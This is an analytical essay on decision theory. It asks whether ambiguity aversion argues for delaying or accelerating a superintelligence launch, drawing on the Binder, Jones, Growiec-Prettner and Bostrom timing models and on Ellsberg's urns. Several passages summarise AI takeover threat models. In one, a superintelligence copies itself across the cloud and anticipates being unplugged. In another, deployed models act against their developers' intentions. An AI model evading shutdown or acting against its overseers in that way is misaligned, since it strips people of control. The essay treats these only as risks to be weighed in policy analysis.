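# Whether ambiguity aversion favors delaying or accelerating a risky AI transition

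## The timing decision and what ambiguity aversion means

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. Economists have studied it since 1961, first with bets on colored balls and later in work on investment, job search and asset prices. It also matters for a society that can build superintelligent AI, meaning a system vastly more capable than humans at many important cognitive tasks. Such a society has to choose when to deploy the system, and nobody knows the probability that deployment would end in catastrophe.

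Decision theorists distinguish risk from ambiguity. Risk is uncertainty with known probabilities, as with a fair die. Ambiguity, also called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty with unknown probabilities. No one has deployed a superintelligent system, so there is no record of how often deployment goes wrong, and a natural guess is that a planner who dislikes ambiguity would delay.

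That guess may be right, but it does not follow from the definition. Launching has a catastrophic worst case. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. Waiting also has a catastrophic worst case, because a society that delays the launch remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and any other dangerous technologies that arrive in the meantime, and the probabilities of those are also unknown. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes the choice as one between two risky paths. A dislike of unknown probabilities therefore counts against both launching and waiting.

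### Danger that accrues and danger that comes with a step

The two dangers depend on time differently. A state risk comes from being in a particular condition, and it adds up for as long as the condition lasts. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could happen. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition. It arises when the move begins, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* but notes that some mentions are older. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk" in *The Precipice*.

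State risks give a reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly, but step risks give no general reason to hurry or delay. The right timing for a step depends on whether waiting would make it safer, which varies from case to case. AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, and the usual hope is that delay would help by giving researchers time to learn how to build safer systems.

The encyclopedia entry also argues that most existential risk (risk to humanity's whole future) is probably step risk, because natural risks tend to be state risks, human-made risks tend to be step risks, and the human-made ones are much larger. This seems too hasty, since nuclear war is a human-made danger, yet exposure to it accumulates year by year, much as with asteroids. A planner who relied on this argument could easily underrate the danger of waiting.

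People have disputed the size of that danger for some time. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from a reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. In the same notes, Kenzi Amodei objects that astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations, which suggests that some stage between a lifeless planet and a star-spanning civilization is extremely hard to pass. If that stage is still ahead of us, it is probably not runaway AI, which would itself spread through space and be visible. The danger would then come from something that strikes before runaway AI. Amodei had no frequency data to support this, and neither did a reader who replied that the known dangers do not look nearly deadly enough to be the hard stage, and took this as evidence that it is behind us.

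### A model of the best date

Binder (2021), which Bostrom lists among the earlier work on timing, presents a short model of the trade-off with three main assumptions. First, until the launch, catastrophe strikes at a constant yearly rate λ, the background hazard. Second, a launch at date T fails with some probability, the transition risk. Failure means extinction, while success permanently removes the background hazard. Third, the planner cares only about the probability of reaching the good outcome, so nothing enjoyed or suffered before the launch counts.

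The first ingredient is the probability S(T) that humanity is still there at date T. In each short interval a fraction λ of the surviving probability disappears, so

dS/dT = −λS, which gives S(T) = exp(−λT).

The second ingredient is the safety of the launch. Let r0 be the transition risk if the launch happens today, and suppose that safety work reduces it at a constant proportional rate k, the risk-reduction rate. At date T the transition risk is then

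r(T) = r0 exp(−kT).

A good outcome requires humanity to survive until the launch and then to survive the launch itself. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

P(T) = exp(−λT) × (1 − r0 exp(−kT)).

To find the best date, take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to T. The result is

d ln P/dT = k r(T)/(1 − r(T)) − λ.

The first term on the right is the proportional gain in launch safety, that is, how fast the chance of a safe launch is growing relative to its present size. The second is the proportional loss from another stretch of exposure. Waiting pays as long as the gain exceeds λ. Because r(T) keeps falling, the gain keeps shrinking while λ stays put, so the two can cross only once, and the crossing is a maximum. Setting them equal gives k r = λ(1 − r), and solving for r yields the transition risk worth accepting at launch:

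r* = λ/(λ + k).

If today's risk r0 is already at or below r*, the planner should launch at once. Otherwise the planner waits until r0 exp(−kT) has come down to r*, and the best delay is

T* = (1/k) ln[r0(λ + k)/λ].

When this expression comes out negative, the delay is zero.

Binder's example uses a transition risk that falls by about 10% a year and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, so r* is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. If the risk today were 20% (my illustrative figure), the best delay would be about 30 years. At the start, waiting one more year raises the chance of a safe launch by about 2.5% of its value and adds a 0.1% exposure to the background hazard. By the end of the 30 years, the gain from waiting another year only equals the added hazard. The full delay raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 80% for a launch today to about 96%.

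Even without ambiguity, the model implies that never launching is always a mistake, however dangerous the launch, because a constant hazard is certain to destroy humanity eventually and any chance of escape is better than none. This conclusion assumes that nothing except a launch would bring the hazard toward zero. The value of λ depends on whose survival counts. It is many times larger if it stands for the yearly chance of death among people now alive rather than the yearly chance of human extinction, and the acceptable risk rises with it.

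The formulas require definite values for λ, r0 and k, and it is hard to see where those would come from. Ord explained the difficulty in an interview with Andy Fitch. To establish that an outcome has a 1% chance, a scientist might want a thousand trials in which it happened ten times. Humanity cannot run trials on its own extinction, so it has to use probabilities based on the best available evidence and a good deal of conjecture. One response is to put best estimates into the formulas anyway and follow the result. The best-known alternative is ambiguity aversion.

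### Ellsberg's urns

The idea goes back to Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which asks readers to imagine two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. Urn II holds 50 of each color. You win $100 if you draw the color you bet on.

Most people do not care which color they bet on in either urn, but they would rather draw from Urn II whichever color they bet on. No assignment of probabilities can explain this. If someone prefers Urn II for a red bet because they think the probability of red in Urn I is below one half, they must think the probability of black in Urn I is above one half, and so they should prefer Urn I for a black bet.

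Frank Knight had considered the same comparison decades earlier and concluded that a person who did not know the proportion would have to act as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg found that people did not feel obliged to act that way.

A second experiment needs only one urn and shows more clearly which principle is at stake. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Offered a choice between betting on red and betting on black, people typically choose red, which has a known chance of 1/3, over black, whose chance lies anywhere from 0 to 2/3. When yellow is added as a winning color to both bets, people typically switch and choose "black or yellow", with a known chance of 2/3, over "red or yellow", whose chance lies anywhere from 1/3 to 1. Yellow pays the same in both bets, so this switch violates the sure-thing principle, an axiom of rational choice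 proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage. Under this axiom, an outcome common to two options should make no difference to the choice between them.

Once they saw the conflict, some people, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, obeyed the axioms or at least said they would. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, violated the axioms, thought it over, and decided to keep doing so. Their persistence is evidence that the preference is more than a slip of attention. It does not establish that the preference is rational, still less that it is a good guide for a decision on behalf of everyone.

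In Ellsberg's account, a situation's ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the information about how likely things are. A situation can be ambiguous despite plenty of information if the experts disagree. Ellsberg's examples of cases likely to be ambiguous include the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. The launch of a superintelligent system resembles the research and the opponent cases, and delaying it for decades would probably add the ambiguity of how several new presidents would perform.

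### Two rules for unknown probabilities

To choose a date for the AI transition based on a preference about urns, we need a rule that turns a range of possible probabilities into a single score for each option. The literature mostly uses two such rules.

The maxmin rule comes from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who published it in 1989. The planner starts with a set of probability distributions, all of which seem possible, and judges each option by its expected value under the least favorable of them. The planner then picks the option with the best score. In the notation of Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, the value of an option f is

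U(f) = min ∫ u(f) dq, with the minimum over all distributions q in the set Δ,

where u measures how good each outcome is. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, work the rule through for the three-color urn, counting the prize as 1 and no prize as 0:

A bet on red scores 1/3, because its chance of winning is 1/3 even in the worst case. A bet on black scores 0, because in the worst case the urn has no black balls.

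The planner prefers red to black, as most people do. For "red or yellow", the worst case is that all 60 of the unknown balls are black, which gives a 1/3 chance of winning, so the planner prefers "black or yellow", which gives 2/3. The planner acts as if there were no black balls when assessing "black" and as if there were 60 when assessing "red or yellow", rather than holding one pessimistic belief about the urn. This matters a lot for a timing decision, because the outcome of launching today depends only on r0, while the outcome of never launching depends only on the background hazard.

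A narrower set produces the same choices, as long as the chance of black runs from somewhat below 1/3 to somewhat above it. Ellsberg proposed a moderate version, in which a person mixes a best estimate with the worst of the distributions that still seem reasonable, in proportions that depend on confidence in the estimate. People who follow this rule act as if the worst outcomes were, in Ellsberg's words, "somewhat more likely" than their best estimates indicate, but they do not expect the worst.

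The smooth ambiguity model is milder in a different way. In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005), the planner considers several possible models of the world, each with its own probability distribution, and weights them by how plausible they seem. The planner computes an option's expected utility under each model, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and then takes the weighted average. If φ is a straight line, the planner is neutral toward ambiguity. If φ is concave, a fall in expected utility under one model lowers the option's score by more than an equal rise under an equally weighted model raises it.

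Suppose that φ is the square root, and that the planner thinks it equally likely that the 60 unknown balls are all black or all yellow. Then:

Bet on red: √(1/3) ≈ 0.577, whichever model is correct.
Bet on black: ½√(2/3) + ½√0 ≈ 0.408.

Squaring a score gives the known chance of winning that the planner would find equally attractive, which makes the two rules easier to compare.

| Bet | Possible chance of winning | Worth under the maxmin rule | Worth under the smooth model |
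|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 | about 0.62 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Both rules reproduce the typical choices, but they penalize ambiguity by very different amounts. To use numbers closer to the AI case, suppose two models of the launch seem equally plausible, one with a transition risk of 5% and the other with 35%. A planner who is neutral toward ambiguity treats a launch today as having an 80% chance of success. The maxmin rule treats it as 65%. The smooth model with a square root gives just over 79%, barely below the neutral figure, and a more sharply curved φ would give a figure between 65% and 79%. The planner can't choose a launch date from these figures alone, because the option of waiting must be evaluated in the same way before the two can be compared.

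Klibanoff and colleagues stress that the smooth model separates how much ambiguity there is, which depends on the planner's beliefs, from how much the planner minds it, which φ represents. The maxmin rule represents both with the set. When a planner uses a wide set, an observer cannot tell whether the planner knows very little or is very cautious, and two people who argue about the set's width may be arguing about either.

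The smooth model needs an extra ingredient for this, the weights on the models. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that an observer cannot in general work out both φ and the weights from a person's choices among ordinary bets. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, gave the model a firmer foundation, focusing on the case where the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities, as when one can open an urn and count the balls or draw from it many times. A one-time launch offers no comparable data, so a planner who uses the smooth model for it will have to defend the weights on judgment alone.

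### Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion

Ambiguity aversion is easy to confuse with risk aversion, but the difference directly affects the timing model. Risk aversion concerns known probabilities. Someone who prefers $45 for certain to a fair coin toss for $100 is risk-averse, and economists explain this by saying that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. In the smooth model, the utility function u applies to outcomes and captures the attitude to risk, while φ applies to expected utilities and captures the attitude to ambiguity. A person can have either aversion without the other.

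Ellsberg's bets isolate ambiguity aversion from risk aversion because they have only two outcomes, $100 and nothing. Between two such bets, anyone who follows expected utility and prefers more money to less will choose the one with the higher probability of winning, however risk-averse they are. Risk aversion therefore cannot explain the preference for Urn II.

The same reasoning applies to Binder's model, although the point does not appear in the literature on it. The model also has just two outcomes, a good future and a catastrophe, so the best policy is always the one that makes the good future most probable. A planner who knew λ, r0 and k would therefore choose the same date with any degree of risk aversion, and the only attitude to uncertainty that can change the date is an attitude to ambiguity. Risk aversion can change the date, even if every probability is known, when there are more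 than two possible outcomes, as when the future is measured in years of life and its value after a successful launch, V, matters. Isolating the effect of ambiguity aversion then requires holding risk aversion fixed.

### One launch, one planner, and four answers

The analysis so far treats the transition as a single event on a single date. Bostrom grants that a real transition would more likely be a series of advances and deployments spread over years, but he expects the basic considerations to carry over. The analysis also assumes that one planner chooses the date for a whole society, when in practice several governments and companies would each make their own choice.

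The second simplification matters because an actor who cares mainly about its own survival faces a higher λ than humanity as a whole does, and so accepts a more dangerous launch. Binder noticed that making a safety technique public can therefore increase total risk, because it may lower the transition risk just enough for the selfish actor to go ahead, at a level that is still too high for everyone else. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) responds to the uncertainty differently, recommending measures that its author expects to help in any case, such as working on AI safety and governance and developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Those measures may well be good ideas, but a planner who has adopted all of them still has to decide when to launch.

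Very little published work applies ambiguity aversion directly to that choice, so most of the argument has to combine economists' results on investment timing with models like Binder's. This could lead to any of four answers. The first is to wait, because the launch is irreversible and its dangers are the ones we know least about. The second is to move early, because the dangers of waiting are also ambiguous and pessimism about the future reduces the value of keeping a decision open. The third is conditional. Miao and Wang proved that ambiguity can either speed up or slow down an irreversible decision, depending on whether it mostly concerns what happens while one waits or what happens after one acts. The fourth is that ambiguity aversion should not decide the matter, and that a planner responsible for everyone's future should act on the best probabilities available, however shaky.

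## The case that ambiguity aversion favors waiting

In the argument for waiting, the launch is like Ellsberg's Urn I, whose odds are unknown, and the present world is like Urn II, whose odds are known. People have lived with disease and war for all of history, and with nuclear weapons since 1945, so they have some idea how often these things kill. Nobody has launched a superintelligence. If the unknown probabilities mostly concern the launch, a planner who dislikes them should discount the launch more than the delay, and wait longer than an ambiguity-neutral planner.

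### Ambiguity about the launch

There is good evidence that the launch is highly ambiguous. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find no historical precedent or close analogy for estimating the chance that AI leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The expert guesses they collect range from 0% to almost 100%, and Ellsberg treated disagreement among experts as a sign of ambiguity.

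*Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a further difficulty. Defining a probability distribution requires a list of possible events, but the most advanced AI may cause harms that nobody has thought of. People betting on Ellsberg's urn at least knew which colors were in it. A planner who applies the maxmin rule only to the listed disasters is probably using too narrow a set, and widening it can lower the launch's score but cannot raise it.

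Binder's timing model can show how much this matters. Keep Binder's figures, with a background hazard λ of 0.1% a year and a transition risk that falls by 10% a year, and suppose that today's risk r0 lies somewhere between 5% and 35%. A higher r0 lowers the chance of a good outcome at every launch date, so the least favorable value is 35% whichever date the planner considers. The maxmin planner therefore behaves like someone who is sure that r0 is 35%:

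T* = (1/0.1) × ln(0.35 × 0.101/0.001) ≈ 36 years.

A neutral planner who uses the average, 20%, waits about 30 years. In general, the maxmin planner waits longer than the neutral planner by (1/k) ln(highest r0/average r0), so ambiguity that affects only r0 always lengthens the delay.

Even if, in the worst case, launching today means certain doom, the planner waits only 46 years. In this model, ambiguity about today's risk can't justify an indefinite ban as long as the planner knows that safety work is reducing the risk at a steady rate.

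### Irreversibility

A launch also removes the chance to change course. Growiec and Prettner expect that an AI takeover would be permanent, because AI capabilities would grow much faster than human ones. They infer that alignment, meaning the match between the system's goals and human flourishing, has to succeed on the first critical try. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, argue that people could not simply unplug the system. It would exist in many copies across the cloud, so nobody would know what to unplug, and it would have anticipated the attempt.

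A planner who delays can still launch later, but a planner whose launch goes wrong cannot undo it. With Binder's hazard, a year of needless waiting carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, and the planner can correct the mistake by launching the following year.

Irreversibility is a reason to wait even when the planner knows all the probabilities, provided that waiting brings useful information or a safer launch. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites work on this case by Wim Naudé and Thomas Gries, which models the development of human-level AI as an irreversible investment and asks when a single actor should make it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, cites a result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that when a technology brings both large benefits and large costs, it can be best to adopt it later if the costs are partly irreversible. Irreversibility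 supports an argument from ambiguity only if the unknown probabilities are those of the launch and the planner will learn more about them before having to commit.

The contrast between a permanent launch and a temporary delay also needs qualifying, because a delay can have permanent effects. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and ending the delay does not bring them back. A nuclear or biological catastrophe during the delay could be as final as one caused by AI. Bostrom also warns that a moratorium could create stigma and bureaucracy that make it permanent, in which case the planner would lose the option to launch.

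What happens if humanity survives is also ambiguous. Growiec and Prettner describe several bad outcomes in which it does. People might lose the ability to run their own affairs, or come to depend on machines they can't repair, which then stop working. A system designed to promote human welfare might use a definition of welfare that many people reject. For example, a system that maximized average welfare would have a reason to keep the population small, by means ranging from birth control to killing.

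Some futures might be worse than extinction, and a maxmin planner who takes them seriously will give the launch a very low score even if human survival is assured. Growiec and Prettner exclude such futures from their calculations by setting the value of being dead at zero and never letting the value of being alive fall below it.

### Who argues from ambiguity and who argues from high risk

Several well-known writers want society to wait, but most of them would want this even if everyone knew the probabilities. Someone who expects almost certain disaster does not need ambiguity aversion to reject the launch.

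The clearest appeal to unknown probabilities is in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025). He imagines you in a taxi with your two closest family members, approaching a drawbridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares this with a company's decision to release a powerful new AI model and lists three differences: no reliable probabilities exist for the AI case, the stakes are far larger on both sides, and the company has not asked the people it puts at risk. He thinks all three increase the obligation to hold back.

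The first difference is an ambiguity argument, and it seems right for the taxi. If the driver had no idea whether the chance of a crash was 1% or 30%, you would have even more reason to refuse the jump. But waiting for the bridge takes only five minutes and is otherwise safe. If one of your relatives were having a heart attack in the back seat, not knowing the odds of the jump would no longer be enough reason to refuse, because you would not know the odds of waiting either.

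Häggström also gives the example of the first nuclear test, in 1945. Beforehand, three physicists examined whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The people in charge went ahead anyway, without knowing, as we now do, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

Häggström's conclusion does not depend on ambiguity, however, because he also puts the current risk from AI well into double-digit percentages. He discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. Aaronson's own figure is 2%, partly because AI might protect us from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own figure but says it is far below the present risk. He adds that nobody should apply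 such a limit to each release separately, because with a 2% risk per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply to Bostrom, relies on grounds other than ambiguity aversion. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, that most people would not accept a high chance of death in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000, and that a launch should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. These objections would be just as strong if the probabilities were known.

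Hunt and Yampolskiy are harder to classify. They seem to appeal to ambiguity when they emphasize that people can't explain or predict what a superintelligent system will do, and they invoke the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on the developers. But they also claim that controlling a self-improving AI is impossible, and that building one is like Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". These are claims about high risk. If a revolver has five rounds in six chambers, the odds are known, as they are with Urn II. The comparison would express ambiguity only if the number of rounds were unknown.

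Yampolskiy later made similar statements. He answered "Keep adding nines" when an interviewer from the research firm Info-Tech asked about his reported 99.99% estimate for extinction within a hundred years.

If control is impossible, it is less clear what a temporary delay would achieve, because the transition risk would never fall. In Binder's model, the best launch date would then be today unless failure were certain. Hunt and Yampolskiy's pause makes more sense if the years before the launch are valuable in themselves, a value Binder's model leaves out.

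Yudkowsky and Soares also base their argument on high risk. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares predicted disaster if anyone builds superhuman AI soon with anything like modern methods and today's understanding. Both still want superintelligence in the long run, and they write that it would be a tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own.

One objection to waiting is that people would die whom superintelligence could have saved by curing aging and disease much sooner. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that "now or never" is a false choice, and that a premature superintelligence would kill the same patients it was supposed to save. In the meantime, they say, biomedical research can continue, narrow AI systems can speed it up, and dying people can have their brains preserved until medicine can revive them. They also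 note that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want their families put at risk for a possible cure.

The strength of this answer depends heavily on the probability of disaster. If a launch today were almost certain to kill everyone, it would not help the dying. If the risk were 20%, a dying patient would have up to an 80% chance of rescue, and the alternatives would have to be weighed against that. Research and narrow AI would save some patients but would come too late for many. No one has ever revived a person whose brain was preserved, so the chance that brain preservation would work is highly ambiguous, and a patient who dislikes unknown probabilities has no obvious reason to prefer it to the launch.

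### Models that reach a similar verdict through risk aversion

Two economic analyses also favor great caution, but because extra consumption loses value as people get richer, not because of ambiguity aversion. In both, a parameter called curvature measures how quickly that value falls. At a curvature of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit. Above 1, utility has a ceiling, so a planner will not risk much even for infinite wealth.

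In the first model of Jones's paper, whose final version appeared in 2024, an AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. At a curvature of 1, the best policy is to run it for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. At a curvature of 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. In a second model, the AI carries a single risk on adoption, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting. This cutoff rises sharply if the AI also halves the yearly death rate, because longer lives do not lose value as extra consumption does.

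Growiec and Prettner compare a future of 1.75% yearly growth without an AI takeover to one of much faster growth after it. If W0 is the value of the first future and WA the value of the second when all goes well, the planner accepts a one-time extinction risk p as long as (1 − p)WA is at least W0, so the cutoff is

p* = 1 − W0/WA.

In their preferred case, with a curvature of 1.5, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the cutoff is 0.28%. If extinction is certain to follow eventually, the planner accepts the takeover only when extinction is at least 196 years away. If the danger grows steadily with consumption, the planner never accepts the takeover. They conclude that with any curvature above 1, the planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

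| Curvature | Jones, 10% growth | Jones, 10% growth and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | not given | not given | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | about 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | not given |

The two analyses agree fairly well at a curvature of 1 but differ by a factor of several thousand at 2, mainly because they use different values of life. Jones uses American estimates, on which a year of life is worth about six years of average consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, and their published cutoffs fit their formula only if people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. With Jones's value of six, the same formula gives a cutoff of about 16% instead of 0.28%. A 16% cutoff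 is still a reason for caution, but it falls within the 10% to 25% range that leaders of AI companies have given for the danger, so the planner might well go ahead.

Neither analysis shows what ambiguity aversion implies, because both assume the planner knows the probability of extinction, and the curvature of the utility function describes only the planner's attitude to risk. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge immense uncertainty about the true probability, but they respond by asking what is the highest known risk the planner would accept.

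Jones's first model can isolate the effect of ambiguity aversion, though Jones does not use it that way. Suppose the curvature is 1 and the yearly extinction risk is either 1% or 2%, with both equally plausible. A neutral planner who averages over the two possibilities runs the AI for about seven and a half years. A maxmin planner plans for 2%, where the best policy is to shut the AI down immediately, and so never turns it on. Both planners have the same risk aversion, so the whole difference comes from ambiguity aversion, which favors waiting here. But only the AI's danger is ambiguous in this example. In Jones's second model, a higher death rate without AI raises the acceptable risk, so pessimism about that rate would count against waiting.

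The models also give little guidance on dates. Growiec and Prettner compare a takeover with no takeover, and Jones notes that delaying until safety work has lowered the risk may be best. Tom Houlden extended Jones's analysis to pauses in "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk" (2024), and corrected code from August 2025 shows that some pause is best in certain cases.

### Is waiting the known option?

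The main objection to this argument is that it treats waiting as Urn II, the urn with known odds. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play goes home safe. He compares humanity without superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient can wait for a better surgeon but may die first. Bostrom also expects the background danger to grow as other powerful technologies appear, which would make the historical record a poor guide to it.

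This objection applies to Growiec and Prettner's comparison, because their world without a takeover faces no extinction risk. They reply that a constant background hazard would only act like a higher discount rate, and that it is several orders of magnitude smaller than the danger from AI. They grant that if AI would reduce the hazard, including that reduction in the comparison would favor the launch.

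Some of the danger during a delay would also come from AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the hazard of moving to more capable models from the hazard of using existing ones. A pause suspends the first hazard, but the second continues because each month of use gives a deployed model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. The paper's example of a 0.01 monthly hazard adds up to an 11% chance of catastrophe in a year. People have only a few years' experience with such models, so this part of the background hazard is almost as unfamiliar as the launch.

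Defenders of waiting can reply that a society could use the delay to reduce other dangers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept, in *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, that nuclear war and bioterrorism are real threats, and a government strong enough to halt AI development could presumably act against those too. Bostrom partly agrees. He thinks effective anti-aging treatments developed without superintelligence would make waiting less harmful and could justify a much longer delay.

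The reply is strong in Binder's model, where never launching is a mistake only because the background hazard stays constant. Suppose instead that the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and that protective work reduces it by 2% a year. The total hazard over all future time is then 0.001/0.02 = 0.05, so humanity would have about a 95% chance (exp(−0.05)) of surviving forever without a launch. If the transition risk today were above 5%, never launching would be better than launching now.

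However, nobody knows whether protective work would reduce the hazard by 2% a year, or at all. A planner who follows the maxmin rule must also use the least favorable rate here, and if Bostrom is right about new technologies, that rate could be negative, meaning the hazard would grow. The reply shows that waiting could become quite safe, but not that its probabilities are known.

Defenders of waiting can still make the more modest claim that both options are ambiguous but launching is more so. This seems plausible for the risk of extinction over the next ten or twenty years. It is harder to defend for longer delays, because a planner who intends to wait fifty years has to guess at the dangers of technologies that do not exist yet.

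## The case that ambiguity aversion favors moving early

A planner who assumes the worst about the launch has no good reason to be less pessimistic about the delay. Other dangers may be larger than they look, and safety research may achieve little. Either possibility would lower the value of every later launch without affecting the value of launching today.

In Binder's model, a launch today leads to a good outcome with probability 1 − r0, whatever the background hazard λ and the risk-reduction rate k. If the launch is later, a higher λ or a lower k makes a good outcome less likely. In terms of Ellsberg's urns, waiting 30 years to launch means betting on three unknown numbers (r0, λ and k) instead of just r0.

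The effect of ambiguity aversion on the best date depends on what the planner fears. With Binder's figures (a background hazard λ of 0.1% and k of 10%) and a risk today of 20%, the best delay was about 30 years. If λ could be as high as 1%, a maxmin planner waits only about 8 years. In this model, fear of a high background hazard always brings the date forward.

Doubts about safety research have a less straightforward effect. If λ is known to be 0.1% but k could be as low as 2%, the delay grows to about 72 years, because the research takes longer and is still worth waiting for. The planner launches at once only if k could be below 0.4%. But if the planner also fears that λ could be as high as 1%, a k of 2% is low enough to justify launching at once, because the acceptable risk λ/(λ + k) is then 33%, which is above today's 20%.

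Defenders of waiting can answer that delay also reduces the ambiguity about the launch. If r0 lies between 5% and 35% and research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the range after 30 years is only about 0.25% to 1.7%. But this calculation assumes that k is known, and a pessimist doubts k too. Estimating how quickly an unbuilt system will become safer is probably as hard as estimating how dangerous it would be now.

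### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom makes the most detailed case for an early launch. He gives each danger a definite probability, so his argument does not rely on ambiguity, and he looks for the launch date with the highest expected value for people who are already alive. A pessimist can use some of his results, but others favor waiting longer.

In his comparison with heart surgery, the untreated patient faces a small daily risk of death that gradually rises. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk but offers many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends partly on how much risk the patient will tolerate, how much they value later years, and how much better life would be afterward.

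Bostrom's simplest model allows only two choices, launching now or never. He assumes that the average living person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a failed launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy as long as

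(1 − r0) × 1,400 > 40, which means r0 < 97%.

The cutoff rises to 99.7% if life after the launch is also ten times as good, and falls to 33% if the launch adds only 20 years to people's lives.

### How long to wait

In the next model, the planner can delay while safety research reduces the risk. The calculation resembles Binder's, except that years lived before the launch now count. In the notation used for Binder's model, with V for the years of life that a successful launch brings, the expected number of remaining years is

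E(T) = (1 − exp(−λT))/λ + exp(−λT) × (1 − r0 exp(−kT)) × V.

The first term is the life people enjoy before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times V. Setting the derivative to zero gives the risk worth accepting at launch:

r* = (λ − 1/V)/(λ + k).

If V is very large, 1/V is close to zero and this is approximately Binder's rule. Bostrom sets λ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and V at 1,400. When research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the acceptable risk is about 19%, compared with 1% in Binder's example. Nearly all of the difference comes from λ, which is 25 times larger because it includes every death, not just human extinction.

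The best delays in Bostrom's models, all with a 10% yearly fall in risk, are as follows:

| Assumptions | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

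Both very fast and very slow safety progress favor an early launch. If the risk today is 50%, the best delay in the basic model is 1.7 years when research cuts the risk by 90% a year, 3.9 years at 50%, 9.4 years at 10%, and zero at 1%. Fast research soon makes the launch safe enough, while slow research adds too little safety to justify the lives lost in the meantime. A very long delay is best only when the risk is very high and progress is slow. With a 99% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, the best delay is 58 years, and if the risk does not fall at all, it is best never to launch.

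Discounting gives less weight to years further in the future, and in the basic model it favors waiting. At a 3% rate, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18, so the cutoff for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to about 44%. However, Bostrom finds that discounting can favor launching sooner if life after the launch would be much better, because impatient people dislike waiting for the improvement.

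To represent risk aversion, Bostrom gives the utility of extra life a curvature of 0.26, a typical figure from studies of how people value length of life. This adds one to two years to the delays in the table. If the risk starts at 50%, the risk accepted at launch falls from about 25% to about 21%.

The effect is modest partly because the curvature is low. Someone with a curvature of 0.26 would accept a gamble that had just over a 60% chance of doubling their remaining (discounted) years and would otherwise kill them immediately. I suspect many people would refuse that gamble, and a planner acting for them should use a higher curvature and wait longer.

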